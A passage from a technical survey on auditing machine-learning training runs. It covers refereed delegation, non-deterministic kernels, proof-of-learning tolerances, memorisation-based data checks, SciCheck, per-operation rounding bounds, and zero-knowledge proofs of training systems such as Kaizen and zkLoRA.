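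Researchers disagree about whether it is realistic to assume that one party is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it is unrealistic in a large public system, because someone who checks only correct results earns nothing and will eventually stop checking. Their system makes solvers submit a deliberately wrong result about once in a thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. They estimate that this would add 500 to 5,000% to the price of a task, which nobody could afford for a large training run. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, are more optimistic. They note that protocols that assume one honest party often seem to work even when neither party is honest by nature, as long as their interests are opposed, and they point to commercial systems that pay people for telling the truth. Rival states have such opposed interests, but two contractors working for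 the same client may not, unless their contract rewards each for exposing the other.

The second trainer also needs the training data, the initial weights and the settings. It sees the whole run, while the referee sees only a small part. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that if a company fine-tunes a closed model for a client, only auditors the company trusts with the weights can check the job.

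Both parties must also answer in time, since otherwise the guilty one could refuse to continue. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer who doesn't reveal a requested hash by the deadline fails the audit. The deadline has to leave enough time for retraining. In the example with 8,000 steps, the longest interval has 400 steps, which take 67 minutes to retrain at ten seconds per step. The trainer therefore needs access to a suitable cluster until the dispute period ends.

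Finally, refereed delegation reduces the referee's work but requires two complete runs, which at least doubles the cost of training. The auditor can lower this cost by checking only a sample of steps or intervals and calling in a referee if one of them fails. The referee then settles the dispute in the same way. However, a single false step can still fall outside the sample and go unnoticed.

### When two honest trainers accuse each other

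All of this fails if even one kernel is non-deterministic. Suppose two honest trainers run the 8,000 steps, and their kernel for the backward pass of attention uses atomic additions. At step 3, their gradients differ in the last bit, and their weights differ from then on. The final hashes don't match, so each trainer has good reason to think the other cheated.

In the next round, both trainers rerun the first 400 steps to produce more closely spaced hashes. But the kernel also gives different results when the same trainer runs it twice, so neither trainer reproduces the state they committed to. When the referee asks for the operations behind a checkpoint hash, an honest trainer may no longer be able to produce them and will appear to have changed their account of the run.

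If the kernel always gives the same result on one type of chip but a different result on another, the protocol runs without error and produces a wrong verdict. The referee finds that both trainers performed the same operation on the same inputs and got different outputs, which is Case 3. A referee whose type of chip matches one trainer's will convict the other. If the referee uses a third type, both trainers might appear to be cheating. Srivastava and colleagues developed rounding logs, and Arun and colleagues built RepOps, to prevent this.

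Numerical noise can also hide real cheating. If one of the two trainers poisoned a batch at step 5,000, the search would still stop at step 3, where noise caused the first difference, and nobody would examine step 5,000.

Before ruling against either trainer in Case 3, a referee should therefore run the disputed operation several times on each trainer's type of chip. If the results vary, the fault is in the kernel, and the dispute doesn't show that either trainer cheated.

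A chip that silently computes one wrong result is harder to deal with, because the operation will give the correct result whenever the referee repeats it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list an open problem in their proposal: how to distinguish such errors from deliberate changes. An auditor could record the faulty step as an exception, load the trainer's state after it, and check the rest of the run from there. But a trainer who had swapped the weights at that step would ask for the same exception, so the auditor would have to limit the number of exceptions and how much the weights may change in each.

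## Accepting a match that is only approximate

Some runs can't be repeated exactly. The trainer may have used kernels with atomic additions, or the auditor may be unable to get the same chips, and nobody can add a rounding log to a finished run. If the checkpoints still exist, the auditor can rerun short stretches of the run and accept weights that are close enough to the saved ones. The auditor must decide how large a difference non-determinism alone could produce, because a cheater can hide any change smaller than that.

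### Proof-of-learning step by step

The scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 is the model for most approximate checks. The trainer has three tasks:

1. Save the weights every $k$ steps.
2. Record, for every step, which examples were in the minibatch, a hash of those examples, and the settings.
3. Encrypt the finished record for the auditor, sign it, and publish it with a date, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have trained the model first.

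The auditor then works through the record:

1. Check the initial weights. If they should be random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the claimed distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
2. Calculate how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and pick the $Q$ largest movements in each epoch.
3. For each of these, load the checkpoint $W_t$, repeat the next $k$ steps with the recorded batches, and call the result $W'_{t+k}$.
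4. Reject the record if $W'_{t+k}$ is further from the trainer's $W_{t+k}$ than a tolerance $\delta$ allows.

The distance in the last step is the reproduction error:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \lVert W_{t+k} - W'_{t+k} \rVert$$

The usual way to measure it is to square the difference in each weight, add up the squares and take the square root.

Jia and colleagues tested the rule of rechecking the largest steps on a run with 390 steps per epoch, whose record contained a single false jump from one model to an unrelated one. Rechecking the largest step of every epoch found the jump, while rechecking the same number of randomly chosen steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. The rule is weaker if the trainer knows $Q$, the number of largest steps rechecked per epoch, so they suggest using a larger $Q$ and adding some random checks.

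Rechecking one step per epoch takes little computation. In a run of 200 epochs, it repeats 200 of 78,000 steps. But the auditor has to see the data for those steps, which by the paper's formula would be about 40% of the dataset.

### How the error grew with the number of steps

Jia and colleagues judged the size of an error by dividing it by a reference distance, $d_{\text{ref}}$. This is the distance between two fully trained models with the same architecture and dataset but different initial weights and data orders. An error of 1 means that the rerun is as far from the original as a separately trained model would be.

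The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. On CIFAR-10, the largest error for a single step was about 0.001. For the whole run of 78,000 steps it was 0.955, even though the rerun had the same initial weights and data order. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below 1. The learning rate made little difference until it reached 1, when training probably became unstable.

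One recommendation is to save a checkpoint about once per epoch, which adds no storage for the many trainers who already save that often. But each interval between checkpoints is then a full epoch, so an auditor who rechecks one interval in every epoch repeats the entire run. Closer checkpoints make each check more accurate and require less computation per check, but they need more storage. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that saving the weights at every step would take over 140 times as much storage as their rounding logs.

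Srivastava and colleagues used rounding logs to train a ResNet-50 to exactly the same weights on three different types of GPU. Jia and colleagues had earlier concluded that nobody could reproduce a whole training run. In their tests, PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered the whole-run error for ResNet-20 only to 0.569 and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. The settings did not help for ResNet-50, probably because they did not remove the main source of noise. These 2021 figures describe ordinary software of the time, and they are still a fair guide to what an auditor can expect from a run that nobody made deterministic.

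### Comparing the error with the distance the weights moved

An error of 0.001, or 0.1% of $d_{\text{ref}}$, should be compared with the length of a single training step, because one step out of 78,000 also covers only a tiny part of the distance between two models. If the steps pointed in random directions, a typical one would be $1/\sqrt{78{,}000}$, or 0.36%, of the total distance from the first weights to the last. If that total is about as long as $d_{\text{ref}}$, the error would be more than a quarter of a typical step.

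Later schemes divide by the distance the weights moved in the segment being checked. Choi and colleagues write $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ for the trainer's checkpoints at the start and end of a segment and $\hat{W}_i$ for the auditor's result, and calculate

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler formula that divides only by the distance the weights moved in the auditor's rerun. If a trainer skipped a segment and recorded the same weights at both ends, the error is exactly 1 under their formula and exactly 2 under the other. An honestly trained segment should have an error close to 0 under both.

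### Setting a tolerance from honest reruns

The auditor can find out how much honest runs vary by training the same segments several times and measuring the errors. Suppose that these errors average 2% of the distance moved, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and follow a bell curve. The tolerance then determines how often an honest trainer fails:

| Tolerance | One honest segment fails | At least one of 10 fails | At least one of 300 fails |
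|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (2 standard deviations above the mean) | 2.3% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 3.2% (3 standard deviations) | 0.14% | 1.3% | 33% |
| 3.6% (4 standard deviations) | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.9% |

A tolerance that looks strict but fair for a single segment will reject almost every honest trainer if the auditor checks 300 of them. The more segments the auditor checks, the wider the tolerance has to be.

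The bell curve is a convenient assumption, and a few reruns won't show the rare large errors that matter most. If 20 honest reruns all stay within the tolerance, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 3,000 such reruns to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The spread also depends on the chip, the network and the segment length, so the auditor should take honest segments from several stages of the run and from both types of chip. The auditor should produce or at least repeat these measurements, because a trainer who supplies them has a reason to make the spread look wide.

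When a segment fails, Choi and colleagues recommend retraining it several more times to see whether the trainer's checkpoint is a clear outlier. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which is about multi-step AI workflows and not training, uses the median distance over several re-executions. A median protects the trainer from one unlucky rerun by the auditor. But the trainer's checkpoint contains noise too, and reruns can't average it out because the trainer ran the segment only once. Reruns also don't help if the tolerance is too wide.

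### Why a tolerance as large as an update is useless

As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few gradient updates. When the check covers a single step, a trainer who did nothing can pass. If the recorded weights didn't change, the reproduction error equals the size of the update the trainer should have made, so the trainer can skip any update of average size or smaller and still pass.

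Such a tolerance also can't tell whether the trainer used the right data. Suppose a minibatch has $B$ examples whose gradients vary around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. Through much of training this variation is larger than the mean, so a normal update has a length of about $\eta\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. If someone replaces a fraction $f$ of the examples with others of a similar kind, $fB$ terms of the average change, and the weights end up a distance of about

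$$\frac{\eta}{B}\sqrt{fB}\;\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = \sqrt{2f}\;\frac{\eta\sigma}{\sqrt{B}}$$

from where they should be. That is $\sqrt{2f}$ times the length of a normal update.

| Tolerance, as a share of a normal update | Share of every minibatch that could be different |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 3.6% | 0.065% |

With a tolerance of one update, half of every minibatch could come from other data without the auditor noticing. With the 3.6% tolerance from the calibration example, the auditor would miss a change of one example in about 1,500. That is a reasonably good check on which dataset the trainer used, but a few poisoned examples could still go undetected. These are rough estimates for plain SGD, and examples with unusually large gradients would be easier to detect.

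Errors within the tolerance can also add up. The auditor starts each segment from the trainer's checkpoint, so no single comparison shows the total. Honest errors point in random directions and mostly cancel. If small differences did not grow during training, 10,000 segments with an honest error of 2% each would shift the final weights by about two segments' worth of movement, while errors of 3.6% that all pointed the same way would shift them by 360 segments' worth. According to Arun and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on heuristic schemes of this kind, so the schemes may suit only low-value tasks.

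### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Rerunning segments is expensive, so an auditor can do it for only a few. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test that covers every segment. A language model does slightly better on texts it has just trained on than on similar texts it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They define the memorisation of a text $d$ by a checkpoint $W$ as

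$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out texts} - \text{loss on } d$$

and look at how much it rises over a segment:

$$\Delta_M(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

If the trainer used a text between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$, this rise should be larger for that text than for texts from other parts of the run.

They tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each segment's texts peaked at the first checkpoint after that segment. The published checkpoints of the Pythia language models showed the same pattern, more clearly for the model with a billion weights than for the one with 70 million. The pattern did not appear when the auditor's list had the texts in the wrong order, or when the checkpoints had not been produced by training.

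To check the data order, the auditor finds the median rise for texts from the whole dataset. If the claimed texts are unrelated to the segment, about half of them will show a rise above the median. In a sample of 1,000 such texts, the chance of finding 560 or more above it would be less than 0.01%.

A related test gives an upper bound on the share of the declared data that the trainer skipped. The auditor finds the value below which 10% of the held-out texts fall, then measures the share of declared training texts that also fall below it. Suppose this share is 1% in an honest segment. If the trainer skipped half the texts, the skipped half would behave like held-out texts, and the share would rise to half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives an upper bound of 55%. In experiments that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the bound was surprisingly close to the true share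 and distinguished even small omissions from honest training.

Both tests worked with a 1% sample of the data. They need the loss on four such samples at each checkpoint, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the tests take 1.3% of the computation used for training. In Choi and colleagues' method, the auditor then retrains every segment that fails either test or shows an unusual change in the weights or the held-out loss, plus a few random ones.

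The tests can't reveal data that the trainer added secretly, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to try, but retraining can. When Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to one segment, the retrained weights differed from the trainer's by more than repeated honest reruns differed from each other. Retraining only catches an addition if the auditor picks the segment that contains it, and modest additions to a few segments would go undetected.

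Researchers have also only observed that models remember recent data in this way, and nobody has proved that they must. Srivastava and colleagues object that the pattern may not always hold. The effect is weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, so the test loses power there. The experiments covered only language models, and models that see the same examples over many epochs may need a different test.

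### SciCheck: a learned judge and spot-checks

Nguyen and colleagues also combine reruns with a statistical test that takes little compute, but they apply the test to the gradients. In SciCheck, a scientist publishes a complete plan for a training run. A second scientist, acting as the auditor, trains a reference model under the same plan. Both record a set of statistics at every step, such as the loss, the size of the gradient, and how far the weights moved.

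A neural network then learns these statistics from the reference run and flags abnormal steps in the submitted run. If it flags more than 30% of the steps, the run fails. A separate rule compares how consistently the gradient entries point in one direction. The auditor also reruns ten random segments of 50 steps each, with a tolerance of ten times the largest error found in the reference run.

The tests used three small networks, which sorted physics data, told cats from dogs, and reconstructed handwritten digits. In the cheating runs, the trainer flipped the signs of some gradients, trained on corrupted data, or skipped the last part of training and filled in the missing part of the record.

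| Run | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Honest | 95.6% to 100% |
| Flipped gradients or corrupted data | 0% |
| Last 10% of training skipped | 31% to 47% |
| Last 30% skipped | 2% to 4% |
| Last half skipped | 0% |

The spot-checks alone performed as well as the full system, and slightly better on the cat-and-dog classifier. The learned judge rejected almost no runs at its original settings. The statistical tests, after the team tuned them for each network, scored between 0.43 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rejecting every run gives 0.40.

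The direction rule is easier to analyse. Flipping a fraction $s$ of the gradient entries multiplies the quantity the rule measures by $(1-2s)^2$. Flipping 30% therefore leaves 16% of it, far below the minimum of 40% of the auditor's value, but flipping 10% leaves 64%, which usually passes. A more serious problem is that the trainer supplies the statistics, so a trainer who copies them from an honest run will pass every statistical test. Nguyen and colleagues accept that only the reruns can catch this.

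The reruns depend on a good tolerance, and the tolerances for the cat-and-dog classifier were badly calibrated. Its GPU kernels were not repeatable, and setting each tolerance at ten times the largest honest error gave values from 0.05 to 0.84, where an error of 1 means that no work was done. With a tolerance of 0.65, a segment passed with an error of 0.58 even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps. The formula for replaced examples implies that, at a tolerance of 0.84, a trainer could replace about a third of every minibatch and still pass.

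Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining, mostly because of the reference run, while the spot-checks took less than 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test forgers who build a record specifically to pass a rerun. As described, their protocol also doesn't check that the segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model. Comparing the committed hashes where one segment ends and the next begins would fix this with almost no extra computation.

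### Bounds for each operation

The auditor can also set a tolerance for each operation instead of a single one for the weights. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this. It narrows a dispute down to one operation, much as Verde does, but the parties look for differences larger than the tolerance instead of unequal hashes, so both can use ordinary, non-deterministic kernels. They then only have to explain the rounding inside that operation.

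Mathematics gives a limit on how large that rounding error can be. If a chip adds $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ one after another, the result $\hat{s}$ differs from the exact sum $s$ by at most

$$|\hat{s}-s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in FP32. For 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values.

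An honest computation on a chip that follows the standard cannot exceed this limit, but the limit is much looser than necessary. For example, the absolute values of 4,096 numbers of size 1 with random signs add up to 4,096, so the limit is about 1. The positive and negative numbers mostly cancel, so the true sum is typically around 64 in size. The limit therefore allows an error of about 1.6% in an operation that is usually accurate to many more digits. If rounding errors behave randomly, they partly cancel as well, and a limit of about $4u\sqrt{n-1}$ times the sum of absolute values holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers, this limit is 16 times tighter.

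The tolerance can also be tighter if the auditor knows how the chip adds. If it adds 4,096 numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, no number passes through more than 12 additions. *DTX* (2026), a design for a training chip, therefore argues that the tolerance for such a chip should grow with the logarithm of $n$, the number of values added. For 4,096 numbers, the worst-case limit for one-by-one addition would be about 340 times too loose. *DTX* also requires exact equality wherever the arithmetic is exact, as in copying data or generating random integers. A training audit should do the same, because rounding can't explain a different data order or a different stream of random integers.

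The alternative is to set thresholds from measured differences between chips. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of Nvidia GPU and compared the output of every operation between each pair of GPUs. They recorded the whole distribution of differences, not only the largest, so that nobody can shift every number by an amount that honest computation produces only rarely. They set the thresholds at three times the largest values they observed. For language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical limits.

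The researchers tested both kinds of bound by trying to change a model's answer while staying within the permitted range. Under the strict worst-case limits, up to 59% of attempts succeeded on the language model BERT-large and up to 13% on Qwen3-8B. The tighter probabilistic limits cut these rates to 0% and at most 2.4%. No attempt succeeded under the measured thresholds, even when they were made three times as wide. None of 1,000 honest runs caused a false alarm, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.3%.

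| | Worst-case bound | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A formula and the size of the inputs | Test runs on a selection of chips |
| Honest chip outside the range | Impossible if it follows the standard | Possible on an untested chip or unusual input |
| Room for a cheater | Large | Small |
| Who can apply it | A referee with little computing power | Several machines that repeat the operation and vote |

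Yao and colleagues use both a mathematical limit and measured thresholds. If the disputed result lies outside the mathematical limit, the referee can reject it immediately. If it lies within the limit, a committee repeats the operation and votes according to the measured thresholds, which works as long as most of its members are honest. Until someone raises a dispute, the system adds about 0.3% to the running time.

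All these tests ran finished models, so they don't show that the method works for training. Errors did not build up from layer to layer within a single run of a model. But a training run feeds the result of each step into the next, thousands of times, and a deviation that is harmless in one answer could grow or accumulate in the weights. The weights and gradients also change during training, so thresholds that fit the start of a run may not fit the end. The tests also used FP32, while most training now uses BF16, which rounds more coarsely.

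### When an approximate check is worth having

An exact check is better if training hasn't started and the auditor can rent the same chips. Deterministic settings make training a few per cent slower, and the auditor then needs no tolerance. But auditors often can't dictate the chips and software. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking the outputs of finished models, predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary wherever auditors must accept several configurations.

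An approximate check can still catch large faults, such as a contractor stopping halfway, training on a different dataset, or handing over a model that has little to do with the transcript. It also works for old runs if the trainer kept the optimizer state and data order along with the checkpoints. The auditor should keep the segments short and first measure how much honest reruns of the same segment differ. If that difference is a large part of the distance the weights moved, shorter segments may help. If they don't, the auditor should report that the run can't be checked this way, because widening the tolerance until honest segments pass would also let false ones through.

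A failed check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't yet prove that the trainer cheated. The auditor can repeat the segment on the trainer's type of chip, or narrow the difference down to one operation and check whether it exceeds the mathematical limit on rounding error. A pass is weaker evidence when the concern is a backdoor or a handful of forbidden examples, since changes that small can fit inside any tolerance wide enough to allow for normal hardware differences.

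## Proving a run to someone who does not rerun it

Replays, spot-checks and refereed disputes all require someone other than the trainer to repeat part of the run and see weights and training data. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer does extra computation to produce a proof that the auditor can check, often within seconds, without repeating any of the run or learning the weights or data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea, and notes that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because training runs for a long time and each step depends on the one before.

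Such a proof uses whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, so numerical noise can't affect it. This also means that most of these proofs don't cover the floating-point computation a GPU performs when it trains a model.

### Writing a training step as equations

The trainer first writes the training step as equations over a finite field. The simplest kind of finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $q-1$, where $q$ is a prime, and every sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by $q$. Addition is exact, so its order makes no difference. For example, the sum 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 came to 1 or 0 in FP16 depending on the grouping, but in the field with $q$ = 1,000,003 both groupings give 1. In this field, −65,504 is 934,499. Adding 65,504 and 934,499 first gives 1,000,003, which leaves remainder 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Adding 934,499 and 1 first gives 934,500,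 and adding 65,504 gives 1,000,004, which leaves remainder 1.

Many proof systems allow only one multiplication per equation, so the trainer has to introduce helper values. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues (2026), in *Spain*, give the example

$$\text{out} = (z_1^2 - 4)(z_2 + 3z_3) - 2$$

which becomes two equations, or constraints:

$$h = z_1 \cdot z_1 - 4 \qquad\qquad \text{out} = h \cdot (z_2 + 3z_3) - 2$$

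For the inputs 3, 2 and −1, $h$ is 5 and the output is −7. The proof shows that the trainer knows values that satisfy every constraint. In a training proof, most of these values are secret, including the weights, the data and the network's intermediate results.

Additions and multiplications fit this form well, but comparisons don't, because a finite field has no order. In the example, −65,504 looks like a large positive number. To prove that one 32-bit number is at least as large as another, the trainer writes the difference as 32 bits. Each bit $b$ needs the constraint $b(1-b)=0$, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and one more constraint requires the bits to encode the difference. A comparison that a processor makes in a single instruction therefore takes 33 constraints.

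For functions such as the exponential, the trainer can use a public table of inputs and outputs and prove that each pair it used appears there. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input to the exponential into five digits and looks up each digit in its own table of 65,536 entries. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, multiplying the five results gives the exponential of the original input, so the method does not need a single table with $10^{24}$ entries.

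### Checking a long sum at one random point

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of sums of products, and many training proofs check these with the sum-check protocol. Suppose the trainer claims that the values of

$$f(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$$

for all four combinations of $x$ and $y$ equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11. The check has two rounds:

1. The trainer adds up over $y$ only and sends the result, $g(x) = 2 + 7x$. The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11$, then picks a random number, say $x = 5$, and computes $g(5) = 37$.
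2. The trainer sends $f(5,y) = 11 + 15y$. The auditor checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 37, picks another random number, say $y = 4$, and gets 71.

Finally, the auditor computes $f(5,4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71$ directly, and the two results agree. The auditor has evaluated $f$ once instead of four times.

A trainer who claimed 12 would have to send a different line in the first round, such as $2 + 8x$. Two different lines meet in at most one point. Unless the auditor happens to pick that point, the trainer then has to defend a second false claim (42 instead of 37), and the final evaluation exposes it. In a field with about $2^{254}$ elements, like the one Liao and colleagues use, there is practically no chance that the auditor picks that point.

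The saving grows quickly, because a sum with $2^n$ terms takes only $n$ rounds. For a product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the trainer can prove one random combination of all the output entries in 12 rounds. The auditor doesn't need to see the matrices, because the trainer commits to them beforehand with a polynomial commitment, which lets the trainer prove the value at one random point without revealing the rest. The trainer can also avoid exchanging messages by deriving the auditor's "random" numbers from a hash of everything sent so far.

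### Linking the steps

A complete proof of training then works roughly like this:

1. The trainer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and the settings, and takes the data order from a source of randomness that the trainer doesn't control.
2. The trainer runs each step in field arithmetic and keeps the intermediate values.
3. For each step, the trainer proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. The proof also shows that the minibatch belongs to the committed dataset and that the step starts from the weights with which the previous one ended.
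4. The trainer folds the proofs of all the steps into one and publishes it with a commitment to the final weights.

Without folding, the auditor would have to check a separate proof for every training step. Folding works because checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can prove that the check was done correctly. The proof for training step 2 shows that step 2 is correct and that the proof for step 1 passed its check. Each later proof does the same for its own step and the proof before it, so the auditor only has to check the last one.

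### Turning fractions into whole numbers

Weights and gradients are fractions, so the trainer has to convert them before any of this can begin. Fixed-point arithmetic multiplies every number by the same scale and rounds to a whole number:

$$\hat{x} = \text{round}(x \cdot 2^f)$$

where $f$ is the number of fractional bits. With $f = 16$ the scale is 65,536. The weight 0.7312 becomes 47,920, because 0.7312 × 65,536 = 47,919.92.

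Adding two such numbers keeps the scale, but multiplying them applies it twice. The number 0.3 becomes 19,661, and 47,920 × 19,661 = 942,155,120. To get back to the normal scale, the trainer has to divide by 65,536 and drop the remainder, which isn't an operation that a field offers. So the trainer supplies the answer and the remainder and proves that

$$942{,}155{,}120 = 65{,}536 \times 14{,}376 + 9{,}584$$

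The answer, 14,376, stands for 0.21936, which is correct to five decimal places. The trainer must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 65,535. Otherwise the trainer could claim the answer 20,000, which stands for 0.305, with a remainder of −368,564,880, and the equation would still hold. Proving the range requires splitting the remainder into bits or using a lookup table, so rescaling takes more computation to prove than the multiplication. In a matrix product, the trainer can add up the products for each output entry at the double scale, then rescale the sum once.

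This kind of division always rounds down. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, round to the nearest whole number by proving

$$2a + c = 2c\,b + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

where $a$ is the product, $c$ the scale and $b$ the answer. In their tests, this raised the accuracy of the trained models by up to 11%.

They also show how softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, can give wrong results. Suppose two probabilities should be one third and two thirds, and values are multiplied by a scale of 1,000 and stored as integers. The exponentials are 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1. Converting the sum to ordinary units first rounds 1.5 up to 2, and dividing by 2 gives 250 and 500. Those stand for 0.25 and 0.5, which don't add up to 1. The trainer has to multiply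 the exponentials by the scale a second time before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

Very small weight updates cause the most trouble. With 16 fractional bits, an update of 0.0000001 is only 0.0066 of a step, so it rounds to 0 and the weight doesn't move. With 24 bits it is 1.68 steps, which rounds to 2 and makes the update 19% too large. FP32 is no better for a weight of 0.7312, because its values there are also $2^{-24}$ apart. Near 0.001, however, FP32 values are 512 times closer together, while fixed-point spacing stays the same. Adam needs even finer steps because it averages squared gradients. A gradient of 0.00001 has a square of $10^{-10}$, which rounds to 0 even with 24 bits.

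More bits make the proof slower. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved one training step of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, on a single image, they measured these times:

| Fractional bits | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 47.5 s | 10.0 ms |
| 13 | 87.8 s | 9.9 ms |
| 14 | 167.0 s | 9.9 ms |
| 15 | 328.3 s | 9.8 ms |

Each extra bit almost doubles the proving time, because the lookup tables double in size. At that rate, 24 bits would take nearly two days per image. Splitting a large table into several small ones, as Liao and colleagues do for the exponential, avoids most of this increase.

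### The proof covers the fixed-point run

Someone who trained a model in BF16 on GPUs and wants a fixed-point proof has to train it again in fixed point. The two runs round differently at every step, and these differences grow during training, so the second run will almost certainly end with different weights. The proof will then be valid only for the retrained model, which nobody uses.

Releasing the fixed-point model would solve this, but the trainer would have to do the whole run in an arithmetic that GPUs are not built for, and the model might lose accuracy. Alternatively, each proof could start from a BF16 checkpoint and show that one fixed-point step ends near the next checkpoint. That brings back the tolerance, which a cheating trainer could exploit.

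Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the difference between fixed point and floating point in proofs about a model's predictions, but not in proofs of training, which are meant to show that the GPUs carried out a particular sequence of operations. The difference should be smaller for trainers who already use integers. For example, finite-field arithmetic can exactly reproduce the int8 matrix products of OPEN-1B, though the run's other operations still involve rounding.

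### Systems from 2023 to 2026

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the first proofs of training for networks with millions of weights. Its figures differ between versions of the paper, one of which reports less than a second of proving time per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 images.

Sun and colleagues found a cheap way to handle ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For every input $Z$, the trainer commits to its absolute value $Z'$ and to a number $S$ that is 1 if $Z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

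$$Z = Z'(2S - 1), \qquad A = Z'S, \qquad G_Z = G_A S$$

where $A$ is the output, and $G_A$ and $G_Z$ are the gradients after and before ReLU in the backward pass. The auditor multiplies the second equation by a random number $r$ and the third by $r^2$, adds all three and checks the total, so one check covers both passes. Since the trainer has committed to the values between layers anyway, the proofs don't have to follow the order of training. The trainer can stack similar matrix multiplications from many layers and steps and prove them together. For 1,024 multiplications, this adds only ten rounds of sum-check.

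*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) showed how to fold the proofs of successive steps efficiently. Its system, Kaizen, took 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, with batches of 16. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, and neither figure depends on the number of steps or the size of the dataset. At that rate, proving one epoch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which is 3,125 steps, would take about 33 days. Kaizen was still 24 times as fast as folding with general-purpose tools.

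Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, a system that also lets outsiders ask questions after training. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later send a function, such as a search for copyrighted images in the dataset, and get back only its result and a proof that the trainer applied it to the committed data. They report audit costs as low as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. ZKAudit doesn't hide the architecture or protect against poisoned examples in the dataset.

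Proofs of language model training have mostly covered fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues prove fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Their system (also known as VeriLoRA) covers the forward pass, backward pass and update for models with up to 13 billion weights, on a single A100. For OPT-13B, a step with one training example took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. At that rate, a job with 10,000 examples would occupy the GPU for three months. The system doesn't combine the proofs for the steps into one, so the auditor would need about ten hours to check them all.

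Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this by proving the finished model's loss instead of the training, although the title calls it a proof of training. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks some texts, so the trainer can't adjust the model to those texts. The trainer then proves the model's loss on them. A low loss on a particular text may also suggest that the model trained on it. But the proof doesn't show where the weights came from, so a model trained on a forbidden dataset passes like any other with the same loss. The proven loss is also that of a copy of the weights that the trainer has converted to integers, not of the original weights.

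| System | What the trainer proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Training steps | 10 million weights | Under 1 s per batch of 64 (one version) | Not compared here |
| Kaizen (2024) | Training steps, folded into one proof | 10 million | 15 min per batch of 16 | 130 ms |
| zkLoRA (2025) | LoRA fine-tuning steps | 13 billion | 4.6 to 13.4 min per example, with commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
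| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Loss of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 s for the main operations | Under 0.5 s |

The systems progressed from 10 million to 13 billion weights partly by proving less. LoRA needs gradients only for its small matrices, and zkLLMPoT leaves out the backward pass. None of these systems has proved the pre-training of a large language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that doing so with existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

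### Proofs about floating-point numbers

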